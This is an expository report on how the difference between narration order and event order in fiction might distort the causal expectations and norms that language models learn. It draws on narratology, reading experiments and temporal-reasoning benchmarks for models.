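# Narration order, event order and the values language models learn from fiction

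## What is the gap between narration order and event order, and why might it affect learned values?

A story's event order is the order in which things happen in its world, and its narration order is the order in which the narrator tells them. The two routinely differ in detective novels, where the murder happens early but the reader doesn't learn how the killer did it until the last chapter.

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it fiction, and they take in every story in narration order. They may therefore pick up wrong ideas about what causes what, what people usually do and what people ought to do. No published experiment seems to have tested this hypothesis by training a model on reordered fiction and then measuring its values, so the argument for it has to rely on evidence about the separate steps.

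### How telling departs from what happened

The distinction comes from the Russian Formalists, a group of literary critics active in the 1910s and 1920s. They called the events of a story the *fabula* and the arrangement of those events in the finished work the *syuzhet*. Garcia Landa, in *Narrative Theory*, traces how the idea changed from Viktor Shklovsky to Boris Tomashevsky. Shklovsky treated the fabula as raw material that the author starts from and the reader can forget. Tomashevsky thought the reader needed it. He defined the fabula as the events in their "logical, causal-chronological order" and the syuzhet as the same events in the order of the work, or "how the reader learns of the action". On his view, the reader rebuilds the fabula from the syuzhet.

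Tomashevsky's fabula is causal as well as chronological. He held that a text with no causal links between its parts has no story and is only description. If he was right, a reader who loses the order of events also loses one of the main clues to their causes. Computer scientists still use his term. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), a survey of recent work on stories and language models, uses "fabula" for the events and "discourse" for the telling.

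The French theorist Gérard Genette, in *Narrative Discourse*, sorted the mismatches between events and their narration into three kinds: order, duration and frequency. The University of Hamburg's handbook entry *Time* still organises the subject around them.

Mismatches of order are the easiest to spot. A flashback tells an earlier event after a later one, and a flashforward tells a later event before an earlier one (Genette's terms are analepsis and prolepsis). The University of Tübingen's teaching page *Time* points out that Virgil's *Aeneid* has both. The poem opens with a storm at sea, seven years into Aeneas's wanderings, and books 2 and 3 then flash back to the fall of Troy and what followed. In book 6 Aeneas visits the underworld and glimpses the Rome of Augustus, a flashforward to a time long after the poem ends.

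Genette's best example is the opening of the *Iliad*, which runs almost exactly backwards. Homer names the wrath of Achilles, then the suffering it brought on the Greeks, then the quarrel with Agamemnon that caused the wrath, then the plague that caused the quarrel, and last the insult to the priest Chryses that caused the plague. If the events are numbered in the order they happened, Homer tells them as 4, 5, 3, 2, 1. Nine of the ten possible pairs of events are reversed pairs, meaning that the later event is told first.

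Most of those steps back go from an effect to its cause, and this is a large part of what flashbacks are for. In Genette's account, a flashback to a time before the main story exists to tell the reader what happened earlier. The textbook chapter *Plot* quotes E. M. Forster's example, in which a queen dies and no one knows why until someone discovers that she died of grief for the king. Holding back the cause makes the reader ask why. So causes and their effects are probably over-represented among the pairs of events that storytellers reverse, although the evidence here is a handful of famous examples, not a count.

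Duration is the relation between how long something takes and how much text it gets. Genette wrote NT for the length of the narrative and ST for the time that passes in the story, and distinguished four speeds:

| Speed | Relation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | NT > 0, ST = 0 | The narrator describes something while the story stands still |
| Scene | NT = ST, by convention | Dialogue, mostly |
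| Summary | NT < ST | Months or years in a few paragraphs |
| Ellipsis | NT = 0, ST > 0 | The text skips the time altogether |

*The Charterhouse of Parma* contains a plain ellipsis. Stendhal asks the reader's permission to pass over three years without a word, then resumes "After three years of divine happiness". Genette used "ellipsis" only for skipped time. He used "paralipsis" for a fact that the narrator omits from a period the story otherwise covers. For example, Proust's narrator describes his childhood household at length and only much later reveals that there was a girl cousin. The difference matters little to the present argument, so this report uses "ellipsis" for both.

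Frequency compares how often something happens with how often the narrator tells it. A narrator can tell once what happened once, but *Rashomon* and *The Sound and the Fury* retell the same events from different points of view, and "every day of the week I went to bed early" covers seven evenings in one clause. Because duration and frequency can both vary, the amount of text about something is a poor guide to how long it lasted or how often it happened. Stendhal gives his lovers' three happy years half a sentence. Researchers call the general problem reporting bias, and it matters for anything that learns about life by reading.

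### Tom, Mara and the bicycle

A small story shows how a mistake about order can become a mistake about blame.

> Tom borrowed Mara's savings. He promised to repay her by June. He lost his job. He hid from her. Mara took his bicycle.

This version is in event order, and most readers will interpret it in roughly the same way. Tom had some bad luck and then behaved badly about it. Mara gave up on her money and took something of his. Maybe she shouldn't have, but Tom wronged her first.

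Here is the same story with the bicycle first and the loan last:

> Mara took Tom's bicycle. He had been hiding from her. He had lost his job. He had promised to repay her by June. He had borrowed her savings.

All ten pairs are now reversed. A careful reader can still recover the correct order of events, but only because of the word "had", which appears four times. Readers tend to assume by default that events happened in the order they are narrated, which psychologists call the iconicity assumption. A reader who misses "had" and relies on this assumption gets a different but coherent story. Mara takes Tom's bicycle. Tom hides from her, as people do from someone who takes their things. He loses his job, perhaps because he can no longer get to work. In the end he has to borrow money from Mara. In this version, Mara is the aggressor and the loan is the last stage of Tom's ruin.

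The order of narration can change the implied order of events even when there are only two. Johnstone (2016), in *‘Oral versions of personal experience’*, gives the example "I punched this boy/ and he punched me". If the clauses were swapped, the sentence would imply that the other boy started it.

Narratives vary in how clearly they signal a change in the order of events. Genette thought that classical narrative never inverts this order "without saying so", but the signal can be a single phrase, such as "Three months earlier", and pages of ordinary past tense may follow it. In a passage from Proust's early novel *Jean Santeuil*, Genette counted nine segments that alternate between "now" and "once", but those two words are mostly missing, so readers have to supply them. He thought it was useless to try to reconstruct the order of events in Alain Robbe-Grillet's novels, because Robbe-Grillet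 deliberately sabotages the time references.

The third telling keeps event order and drops the promise:

> Tom borrowed Mara's savings. He lost his job. He hid from her. Mara took his bicycle.

There are no reversed pairs here, so working out the order of events perfectly doesn't help. The word "borrowed" still implies that Tom owes the money, but the date and his promise are missing. Mara now looks more like a lender who ran out of patience with an unemployed friend.

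*Towards a Model-Theoretic View of Narratives* (Castricato, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) treats a story as a set of statements, and any such set is true in many possible worlds. The paper's example is "Jay wears blue. Ali plays cards with Jay", which is compatible with Ali wearing any colour. Similarly, the shortened story of Tom and Mara is compatible with a world in which Tom promised to pay by June and with one in which Mara told him to take as long as he liked. Tom is much more to blame in the first world.

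Real storytellers make such choices constantly, and usually without malice. The linguist William Labov, who recorded ordinary people's accounts of their own lives for decades, argued that a story is a theory of causes. In his account, the teller starts from the event most worth reporting, asks what led to it, then asks what led to that, and continues back to something that needs no explanation. The story begins there.

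Harold Shambaugh, one of the men Labov recorded, described how a Norwegian sailor cut his throat in a bar in Buenos Aires. Shambaugh's story begins with him and his shipmates having a drink. The Norwegian, a stranger, comes over with "a bunch o' junk" about Shambaugh sitting with the Norwegian's woman. Shambaugh shoves him and tells him to go away, and the next thing Shambaugh knows, he is on the floor. Labov suspected that there may really have been a woman at the table who had arrived with the Norwegian. He thought the Norwegian would have begun the story much earlier, with a legitimate complaint. Labov based this interpretation on how bar fights went in other stories he collected, and nobody can check it now. Still, it shows how much of the blame depends on where the teller starts and what the teller leaves out.

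### What a model has to work with

Nobody hands a language model the event order of the stories it reads. Training works as follows. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that this token becomes a little more probable in that position. Then it does the same again, over and over, across the whole collection of text. Castricato, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Fabula Entropy Indexing*, write what the model learns to approximate as

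P<sub>θ</sub>(tok<sub>n</sub> | tok<sub><n</sub>),

the probability of token number n given all the tokens before it, where θ stands for the parameters.

That formula does not include event order. A model trained on the backward telling of Tom and Mara learns something about which words follow "Mara took Tom's bicycle", and those words are about hiding. For a sound idea of cause and effect, it would need to know which *events* follow the taking of a bicycle. Learning which words come next is nearly the same as learning which events come next when a story is told in event order, but not when it is full of flashbacks.

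A model can still work out the order of events, and doing so often improves its predictions. If Tom says two pages later that he should have paid in June, the line is easier to predict for a model that has placed the promise before the bicycle. A model can also learn what tends to come with the token "had". But training favours a grasp of event order only where it improves next-token prediction, and a lot of text is easy enough to predict without it.

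Late explanations raise a further difficulty. In Proust's novel, the narrator's grandmother insists on being photographed in her beautiful hat, which looks like silly vanity. Much later, the reader learns that she knew she was dying and wanted to leave her grandson a picture in which she did not look ill. A human reader then thinks better of her, and a model with both passages in its context may do something similar. But training also scores the model's predictions on the earlier pages, which it makes without the later explanation, when vanity is the natural reading.

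### Three things that go by the name of values

"Values" is a loose word that often covers three different things. One is causal expectations, which are beliefs about what leads to what, for instance that unpaid debts lead to quarrels. These aren't values in the ordinary sense, but they belong in the discussion because blame depends on beliefs about causes, such as whether Mara struck first or struck back.

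The other two are norms. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguish the descriptive norm, which is what most people do, from the injunctive norm, which is what people approve of or think others ought to do. They note that the two are easy to confuse because what people approve of is often what they typically do. The two norms can differ in the case of littering, which they used for a series of experiments.

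In one experiment, 139 visitors to a hospital returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. There was no bin nearby. When the floor was clean, 11 percent threw the handbill on the ground, compared with 41 percent when the experimenters had covered the floor with rubbish. Some visitors had just seen an accomplice of the experimenters drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the state of the floor. Of these visitors, 6 percent littered on the clean floor and 54 percent on the dirty one, compared with 14 and 32 percent of those who had only seen the accomplice walk past. The widening of the gap was statistically significant, but the separate changes on the clean and dirty floors were not. Disapproval of littering was strong and widespread at the time, and presumably no weaker among people who happened to park on a dirty floor, but those people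 saw evidence that others had littered.

The experiment studied people, so it is only indirect evidence about language models, but it shows that beliefs about what people do and beliefs about what they should do can change separately. A model might come to believe that lenders often seize their friends' bicycles, because quiet repayments make dull stories, and still say firmly that they shouldn't. Misreading the backward telling would first distort the model's expectations about what causes what. Losing the promise would do a different kind of harm, because the model could not tell that Tom had broken an injunctive norm.

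### The hypothesis as a chain

The claim that narration order distorts learned values needs several things to be true, and the sections that follow test them in turn:

1. Stories often tell events out of order, and often leave events out.
2. Language models sometimes fail to recover event order from what they read.
3. When they fail, they tend to take what comes first in the telling for the cause, and they learn routines with the steps in the wrong order.
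4. They fill in missing events badly, or not at all, and so misjudge what usually happens.
5. These errors survive training on a whole library of text and settle into the model's general expectations.
6. From there they spread to its judgments about what people ought to do.

Any of these links could be false. Tense and phrases like "Three months earlier" may give a model everything it needs to work out the order of events. Mistakes about individual stories may vary enough to cancel out. The many texts that follow event order may outweigh the ones that don't, and the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may overwrite whatever moral lessons it learned from fiction. The links also don't all depend on one another. The story with the missing promise misleads even though it tells no events out of order, so models could be excellent at working out order and still learn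 the wrong thing from what narrators leave out.

The evidence is thinnest for the later links. Liu and colleagues say researchers have yet to properly investigate how pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict the next token, affects the way they handle narrative.

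## How often do stories depart from event order, and how do human readers cope?

Some famous works, such as the *Iliad*, depart from event order. How often stories do this depends on which pairs of events one counts.

Take a story of ten events, numbered in event order, whose narrator begins halfway through and then tells the beginning as one long flashback:

> 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

Only one of the nine neighbouring pairs is a reversed pair, namely the step from 10 back to 1. But ten events make 45 pairs in all, and 25 of them are reversed pairs, since the narrator tells each of the five later events before each of the five earlier ones. Another narrator never strays far from event order but likes sentences such as "Before she locked the door, she fed the cat":

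> 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10, 9

Now five of the nine neighbouring pairs are reversed, but only five of all 45 pairs are. Small reversals inside sentences therefore raise the count of reversed neighbouring pairs, while a flashback that runs for chapters barely changes it.

### Counts and ratings for short texts

The usual figure for ordinary writing comes from Qiang Ning and colleagues, who found that in 60 to 70 percent of neighbouring event pairs in human-written text, the event that comes first in the text also happened first. *Go Back in Time* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites this finding. Reversed pairs probably make up only part of the remaining 30 to 40 percent, because the order of many pairs is unclear. The 60 to 70 percent figure covers human writing in general, not just stories. In a test corpus of stories from 2026, which the next section describes, 23.9 percent of the pairs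 are reversed.

Han and colleagues wanted a language model to write flashbacks, so they first checked how often one followed event order without help. They trained BART-base, a small model of the time, on five-sentence stories about everyday life. Human annotators judged the order of neighbouring events in the stories it wrote, and more than 80 percent of the pairs were in event order. In a typical story, Tom looks forward to a date, takes his girlfriend to the cinema, has a great time and can't wait to go back. The model seems to follow event order even more often than human writers do, but the comparison is loose because the human figure comes from many kinds of text and the model's training stories were already mostly in event order.

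The researchers then added a label between consecutive events to mark whether the second should happen before or after the first. The best version of the model produced a flashback when asked about 57 percent of the time, counting unclear cases as successes. Some of the results made no sense, such as a story in which a police officer gives a driver a ticket and afterwards a warning. Han and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few flashbacks for the model to learn them properly.

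Newer models still keep closer to event order than people do, but the gap looks modest. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used a model to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated all 61,608 stories on several hundred features. On a scale from 1 (no flashbacks or flashforwards) to 5 (dominated by them), the human stories averaged 2.58 and the models' stories 2.31. For jumps across time in general, the averages were 2.40 and 2.12. The models' stories scored higher on the continuity of the causal chain from the opening incident to the ending, with 4.20 against 3.92. Russell and colleagues give the example of a mystery, which a human might open at the funeral and work backwards through decades, while a model goes from the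 first clue to the grand reveal.

These are ratings, not counts, so nobody can convert 2.58 into a percentage of reversed pairs. They suggest that the average published short story uses flashbacks to some extent but doesn't depend on them. Gemini's ratings agreed well with those of human readers on a sample of 240 items (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Length is a bigger concern, because a longer story has more room for a flashback. In the held-out test set, the median human story had 4,973 words and the median model story had 3,355. The researchers showed that length doesn't explain how well their full set of features separates human stories from model stories, but that leaves open how much length contributes to this one difference.

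Russell and colleagues report that a detector flagged nearly 20 percent of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated. If developers train later models on AI-generated novels like these, which follow event order somewhat more closely than human-written novels do, narration order would be a slightly smaller problem for those models than for earlier ones.

### Whole books

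Labelling every pair of events in a novel is slow, so researchers who study thousands of books use a substitute, which Olivier Toubia and colleagues introduced in *How Quantifying the Shapes of Stories Predicts their Success* (2021). They cut each text into chunks and turned each chunk into a list of numbers, chosen so that chunks about similar things get similar numbers. In order, these lists form a path through a space of meanings. For almost 50,000 texts, including films and academic papers, the researchers measured how fast the path moves, how much ground it covers and how roundabout it is (its "circuitousness").

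Piper and Toubia (2023) applied the same approach to 2,348 books published since 2001, in ten categories. They found that non-linearity was strongly associated with imaginative writing. If their measure tracks event order even roughly, a learner should expect the most trouble with fiction, and the 60 to 70 percent figure for text in general would be too optimistic for novels.

But circuitousness may not track event order very well. *GraphLit* (2026), a study of character networks in literature, describes highly circuitous books as ones whose events come in an unexpected order. That reading is generous, because the measure is based only on what each chunk of text is about. A thriller whose chapters alternate between a kidnapper and a detective would trace a winding path even if it told events in strict order. A flashback to an earlier quarrel between the same two people at the same kitchen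 table might hardly bend the path. *GraphLit* also found that books whose social patterns repeat from one block of text to the next tended to be less circuitous, which gives some support to this worry and suggests that the measure partly reflects which characters are present.

Book length also distorts measures of circuitousness. *Semantic Novelty at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 28,606 books, found a 93 percent correlation between circuitousness and length. Circuitous books also seemed to attract more readers, with a correlation of 0.41, but this fell to 0.11 after adjusting for length. Zimmerman (2026), in *Semantic Novelty Trajectories in 80,000 Books*, compared 28,730 books from before 1920 with 52,796 from roughly 1990 to 2010 and found circuitousness 67 percent higher in the modern ones. If the modern books were longer, that alone could explain much of the rise, so the comparison doesn't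 show that modernism led novelists to depart more from event order.

Films are no better documented. Researchers have charted the event order of ten popular films, scene by scene, but they picked those films because they were nonlinear. So the first link of the hypothesis has decent support for small reversals and some for flashbacks in short fiction. The evidence for the long flashbacks of novels and films, which reverse the most pairs, is still mostly examples.

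### What readers assume, and what changes their minds

By default, readers assume that events happened in the order in which they are told, which is called the iconicity assumption. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) reviews the evidence for it. Readers build a mental model of the situation in the text and attach each new event to the most recent one. When they read "He patted the dog and jumped the gate", they take the patting to have come first, though "and" doesn't specify the order. Zwaan and Radvansky suggest that readers do this because people experience real events in the order in which they happen.

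Zwaan set out a stronger version in 1996, which the linguist David Dowty had discussed a decade earlier. It holds that readers expect events in adjacent clauses to follow each other closely, with nothing important in between. If a man enters a room, looks around and opens the window, readers don't imagine that he made a phone call before opening it. Some languages, such as Kâte in Papua New Guinea, have grammar that marks whether one event follows another directly or after a lapse in which nothing significant happened.

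The stronger version makes omissions harder to notice. In the shortened story of Tom and Mara, "He lost his job" comes straight after "Tom borrowed Mara's savings", and a reader who expects no gap has no reason to suspect that a promise was left out.

Readers do respond when a narrator announces a gap in time. Zwaan and Radvansky describe a 1983 experiment in which Anderson, Garrod and Sanford gave people a story about watching a film. The story skipped ahead by either ten minutes or six hours. After the six-hour jump, people who continued the story were less likely to mention the projectionist, and sentences about him took longer to read. Readers had apparently stopped keeping the cinema scene in mind. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the time jump from that of a change of place, because six hours later the main character has probably gone home.

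Several kinds of cue can cancel the default. One is tense, as in the "had" that makes sense of the backward telling of Tom and Mara. Connectives such as "before" and "after" give the order explicitly. "Because" usually puts the effect ahead of the cause, as in "the fire went out because Cathy poured water on it". But how much "because" helps depends on the reader's knowledge. In experiments that Zwaan and Radvansky review, it made a sentence easier to understand only when one event could plausibly have caused the other. It did not help with "Susan called the doctor because the baby played in his playpen".

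Readers can also use world knowledge alone to work out the order of some events. A reader who learns that Fred ate his salad and gave the waiter his order knows that he ordered first, whichever the text mentions first. If Fred mailed a letter and got a haircut, the reader has to rely on the text. World knowledge is less independent of text for a language model than for a person. People learn how restaurants work partly by eating in them, whereas a model trained only on text has to learn the usual order of events from the same kind of writing it is interpreting.

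Dates and clock times would be the most reliable cue, but novelists use few of them. *What time is it?* (2020) searched 52,183 novels for explicit mentions of the hour and found so few that it needed models to guess the time of day from other words. To fill the long stretches between mentions, its software assumed that the clock stands still for a while and then moves forward, which is similar to the iconicity assumption. The search covered hours of the day and not phrases such as "three months earlier", so it shows only that one kind of time cue is rare.

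### How well people recover event order

People make mistakes about the order of events even when the text contains every cue they need. *Discourse Organization in the Comprehension of Temporal Order in Narrative Texts* (Ohtsuka and Brewer, 1992) is the classic demonstration. Earlier psychologists had shuffled the sentences of ordinary stories and found that people struggled, but shuffling also breaks the links between sentences, so that a phrase such as "after this" ends up referring to the wrong event. Another drawback of using ordinary stories is that people can often guess the order from what they know of the world.

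Ohtsuka and Brewer therefore invented two sequences of 14 events with no natural order. In one, the president declares National Pickle Week, meets Miss America and walks in the Rose Garden. In the other, a woman named Sara walks through a forest and sees a bear, some redwoods and a campfire. The researchers wrote five tellings of each sequence and clearly marked every departure from event order with phrases such as "Earlier in the walk, right after she had seen the bear".

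A hundred students each heard one telling twice, without taking notes, and then answered 20 true-or-false questions about which events came before which. None concerned events next to each other in event order, so the students had to infer the answers. A separate group read the passages and kept them at hand while answering. Guessing would give a score of about 10.

| Telling | Example of the order | Heard twice, no notes | Read, with the text at hand |
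|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1, 2, 3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| Backward | 3, 2, 1 | 14.9 | 18.8 |
| Flashback | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 14.7 | 17.3 |
| Embedded (starts in the middle and works outwards) | 3, 4, 2, 5, 1 | 13.6 | 18.2 |
| Flashforward | 1, 2, 5, 3, 4 | 10.3 | 15.2 |

The students who heard the canonical telling did significantly better than everyone else, and those who heard the flashforwards did significantly worse. The differences among the other three groups were small enough to be chance. If students either knew an answer or guessed with a 50 percent chance of being right, a score of 17.7 means knowing about 77 percent of the answers, 14.7 means about 47 percent, and 10.3 means about 3 percent.

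The flashback passages moved only three of the 14 events, yet they were about as hard for listeners as passages that told all 14 backwards. Ohtsuka and Brewer explain this by how the listener fits each new event into the story. In a backward telling, every event attaches to the front of the chain built so far, which is unnatural but the same each time. With a flashback, the listener has already joined event 1 to event 3 and must reopen the chain to insert event 2. A flashforward is worse, because event 5 arrives when the chain ends at event 2, and the listener must hold it in memory until events 3 and 4 have been told. The explanation doesn't fit the results perfectly, since it led the researchers to expect backward tellings to be clearly easier than flashbacks, and they weren't.

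The last column suggests that much of the difficulty comes from memory. With the text in front of them, readers of the backward passage did almost as well as readers of the canonical one. This is the fairer comparison for a language model, which can refer back to anything in its context while it answers. But readers of the flashforward passage got nearly a quarter of the questions wrong even when they could look back at the text.

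Real stories are in one way easier to follow than these, because their events are usually connected, so a reader can often work out that a quarrel must have come before a divorce. They are also harder, because few novelists say exactly where each displaced event belongs, as Ohtsuka and Brewer did for their listeners.

Ohtsuka and Brewer argue that authors tell stories in an order that is harder to follow because many texts exist to entertain or persuade, and ease of understanding comes second. Han and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked people to rank machine-written stories by interest, on a scale of 1 to 5. Among the five-sentence stories, each extra request for a flashback was associated with a rise of about 0.39 in the ranking, after adjusting for how coherent and how varied the stories were. Among longer stories the effect was much smaller and could have been chance.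 Authors who want to hold a reader's attention have a reason to tell events out of order, often the most dramatic ones.

### When the default does harm

Low scores could mean that people guess when they are unsure, rather than fall back on narration order. But in later experiments with nonlinear videos, viewers' judgments of event order shifted towards the order in which they had seen the events. Event order did not bias their memory of which scene the video had shown first.

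In a second experiment, viewers learned where each scene belonged in time as they watched. The bias in their judgments of event order disappeared, but their memory of the narration order shifted towards event order. The researchers interpreted the iconicity assumption as a Bayesian prior, a starting guess that people hold until they get better evidence.

A short calculation shows when such a guess is a good one. Let *p* be the share of pairs that the narrator tells in event order. Let *m* be the share of reversed pairs that the reader fails to recognise, either because the narrator gave no cue or because the reader overlooked it. Suppose also that no cue ever makes a pair in event order look reversed. When the reader has noticed no cue, the chance that the default is right is

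*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

Suppose four pairs in five are in event order, so *p* is 0.8. A reader who misses one reversal in ten will be right about 98 percent of the times they assume event order. This drops to 89 percent for a reader who misses half of the reversals, and to 80 percent for one who ignores every cue. These values are only illustrations, but they show why the habit survives, since it almost always works for a reader who pays attention to tense and connectives.

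In all the remaining errors, however, the reader puts the later event first. If storytellers are especially likely to tell effects before their causes, as the famous examples suggest, these errors will also cluster where the reader decides who started a conflict. A reader could order 44 of the 45 pairs in a ten-event story correctly and still believe, wrongly, that Mara took the bicycle before Tom borrowed the money.

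Language models are trained on enough text to learn the default assumption, that events happened in the order they are told, and the cues that override it. Their risk depends mostly on *m*, the share of reversals they fail to detect, which researchers can estimate by giving them stories and asking which event happened first.

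## Can language models recover the order of events from a story?

Recent language models can usually work out the order of events in a short story, but they still make many mistakes on flashbacks. The best evidence comes from Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), who tested five models on 360 short narratives in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. When the story and an accompanying list of events both followed event order, the best model correctly ordered about 91 percent of the pairs it answered. When both put the later event first, this fell to 74 percent. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of how well the most capable models handle a whole novel.

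### Labelling pairs of events

Researchers call this task temporal relation extraction. A person or a program labels how two events in a text relate in time, such as "before" or "after". A text with *n* events has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to label, so a story with 17 events has 136 pairs and one with 78 events has 3,003.

"Before" and "after" aren't always enough to describe the order of events, since events take time and can overlap. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen listed every way two stretches of time can relate to each other. There are 13: six relations, the reverse of each, and equality.

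| X's relation to Y | Meaning | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Before | X ends, and Y starts some time later | After |
| Meets | X ends exactly when Y starts | Met by |
| Overlaps | X starts first and ends partway through Y | Overlapped by |
| Starts | They start together and X ends first | Started by |
| During | X starts after Y starts and ends before Y ends | Contains |
| Finishes | X starts later and they end together | Finished by |
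| Equals | They start and end together | Equals |

The number 13 comes from comparing the start and end of X with the start and end of Y. Each of the four comparisons has three possible results (earlier, the same or later), which gives 81 combinations. Most are impossible. For example, X can't end before Y starts and also start after Y ends. Only 13 combinations can describe two stretches of time.

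Some relations follow from others. If Tom borrowed the money before he lost his job, and lost his job before Mara took the bicycle, then he borrowed the money before she took the bicycle. Other combinations allow more than one relation. If X overlaps Y and Y overlaps Z, then X may overlap Z, end exactly when Z starts, or end before Z starts.

Stories often don't give enough information to choose among all 13 temporal relations. For example, in "He hid from her. Mara took his bicycle," the hiding came before the taking if he had stopped hiding by then, but contains it if he was still hiding. For questions of blame, which event started first usually matters more than these finer distinctions.

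Researchers usually score such a test by accuracy, the share of pairs labeled correctly, but accuracy can mislead badly when most pairs have the same label. In the test by Sakhawat and colleagues, "before" is the right answer for 60.7 percent of pairs, so a program that always answers "before" gets 60.7 percent without reading anything.

Macro-F1 is a fairer measure. For each label, the researchers calculate precision (how often the program is right when it gives that label) and recall (what share of the pairs that should have that label get it). They combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and average the scores over all the labels. The program that always prints "before" has a precision of 0.607 and a recall of 1 for that label, so its F1 there is 0.755. It scores zero on the other 12 labels, so its macro-F1 is 0.058.

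This matters for the hypothesis about values because reversed pairs are a minority, so a model could get nearly all of them wrong and still have a respectable overall accuracy.

### Two decades of news articles

Most tests of this kind use news. The standard early corpus was TimeBank (2003), which contains 183 news articles (Rogers, Smelkov and Rumshisky, 2019, *NarrativeTime*). Its annotators could choose which pairs of events to label, so they overlooked many. For TimeBank-Dense (2014), annotators labelled every pair of events in the same sentence or in neighbouring sentences in 36 of those articles.

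Labelling everything caused a different problem, because annotators had to answer even when a question had no good answer. Ning, Wu and Roth (2018), in *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations*, give the example of a report that Serbian police tried to restore order and that at least 51 people died in clashes. The police intended to restore order, but it is unclear from the report whether they ever did, so there is no good answer to whether that came before the deaths. Agreement between annotators was often around 60 percent or lower. In RED, another news corpus, agreement on the order of events was about 41 percent, according to *TIMELINE* (2023).

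Ning and colleagues made two changes in their own corpus, MATRES, which used the same 36 news articles as TimeBank-Dense. They put intentions, opinions and hypothetical events on separate timelines, and they compared only when events started. Crowd workers got 67 percent of test questions about start points right, but only 37 percent of those about end points. With these changes, two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.84.

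*TORQUE* (Ning, Wu and colleagues, 2020) replaced labels with questions in ordinary English. It contains 21,000 questions about 3,200 two-sentence news snippets. Given "He ate his breakfast and went out", a program can work out what happened after breakfast simply because the sentence contains only one other event. To guard against such shortcuts, the question writers also produced contrasting versions, such as "What happened before he ate his breakfast?", to which the right answer is "nothing". After training on the task, RoBERTa-large, a strong model of the time, got 51 percent of the answers exactly right, about 30 points below the human score.

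There is much less annotated fiction. Rogers and colleagues list corpora that include 100 fables and 320 one-paragraph stories, and they added a fiction corpus about as big as TimeBank-Dense. Zhang and Xue (2018), in *Structured Interpretation of Temporal Relations*, annotated 235 documents, a mix of news and Grimm fairy tales. They found that the two genres present time very differently, so a model's score on news is weak evidence of how it would do on fiction. Fables and fairy tales probably aren't a good substitute for novels either, since stories for children tend to present events in a simpler order.

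The shortage hasn't gone away. Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025), in *NarraBench*, reviewed 78 benchmarks for understanding narrative and could get data for only half of them. They matched just four of those to the order of events. (Events that the text implies but never states need separate tests, such as TRACIE.)

More recent models do fairly well on short pieces of ordinary text. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) took three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. Human annotators and three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled pairs of neighbouring events for order and cause. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68 among the human annotators and 0.54 to 0.58 between the models and the human labels, so the models did somewhat worse than people. However, these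 figures average order and cause together, and three sentences leave little room for a flashback.

### When the text mentions the later event first

An overall score can hide a model that simply assumes events happened in the order in which the text mentions them. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, looked for this habit directly. They began by measuring how far a corpus encourages it, with what they call a bias score:

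b(*p*<sub>1</sub> < *p*<sub>2</sub>, before) = *c*(*p*<sub>1</sub> < *p*<sub>2</sub>, before) / Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *c*(*p*<sub>1</sub> < *p*<sub>2</sub>, *r*)

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the positions of two events in the text, so *p*<sub>1</sub> < *p*<sub>2</sub> means event 1 appears first. The letter *c* stands for a count of such pairs, and the sum runs over all labels *r*.

Suppose annotators labelled 1,000 pairs of events in a corpus, marking 500 "before", 320 "after", 30 "equal" and 150 "vague". The bias score for "before" is 500/1,000, or 0.5, and the score for "after" is 0.32. The counts are made up, but the scores match the 0.50 and 0.32 that Fang and colleagues report for MATRES. Among the pairs labelled "before" or "after", the event that comes first in the text also happened first in 61 percent of cases, at the low end of the usual 60 to 70 percent for neighbouring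 events.

The researchers then picked out the test items that go against the habit, where the first-mentioned event happened after the other event or at the same time. They compared scores on these conflict items with scores on the rest of MATRES. The scores below are micro-F1, which pools all the answers and here works much like accuracy.

| Model | Conflict items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on the task | 59.2 | 76.8 |
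| GPT-3.5, not trained on it | 2.6 | 85.8 |

A program that always put the first-mentioned event first would score zero on the conflict items, and GPT-3.5 behaved almost exactly like such a program. Two other wordings of the prompt gave similar results.

Fang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 relied on position because it processes text in one direction and may have had no training on questions about time. Direction can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also processes text in one direction and scored 37.6 on the conflict items, close to its overall score of 39.8. On TORQUE, GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher F1 on the conflict items than overall (50.7 against 45.5). The collapse therefore seems limited to GPT-3.5 on one kind of test.

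They also tried to correct the habit with counterfactual data augmentation. For RoBERTa, they had another model write short texts with two events in an unusual order, discarded those that reinforced the usual patterns of tense and narration order, and added the rest to the training data. For GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, they first asked the model for its answer, then had it write paragraphs in which the same two events had a different relation. They showed it those paragraphs as examples before asking again.

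On the conflict items, examples written with an instruction to contradict GPT-3.5's first answer raised its score from 2.6 to 16.6. Examples written without that instruction raised it to 15.1, so most of the gain on this measure came from having examples at all. RoBERTa and ChatGPT each got very slightly worse on these items, though their overall scores rose. A modest amount of extra training text in unusual orders therefore did not weaken RoBERTa's reliance on narration order.

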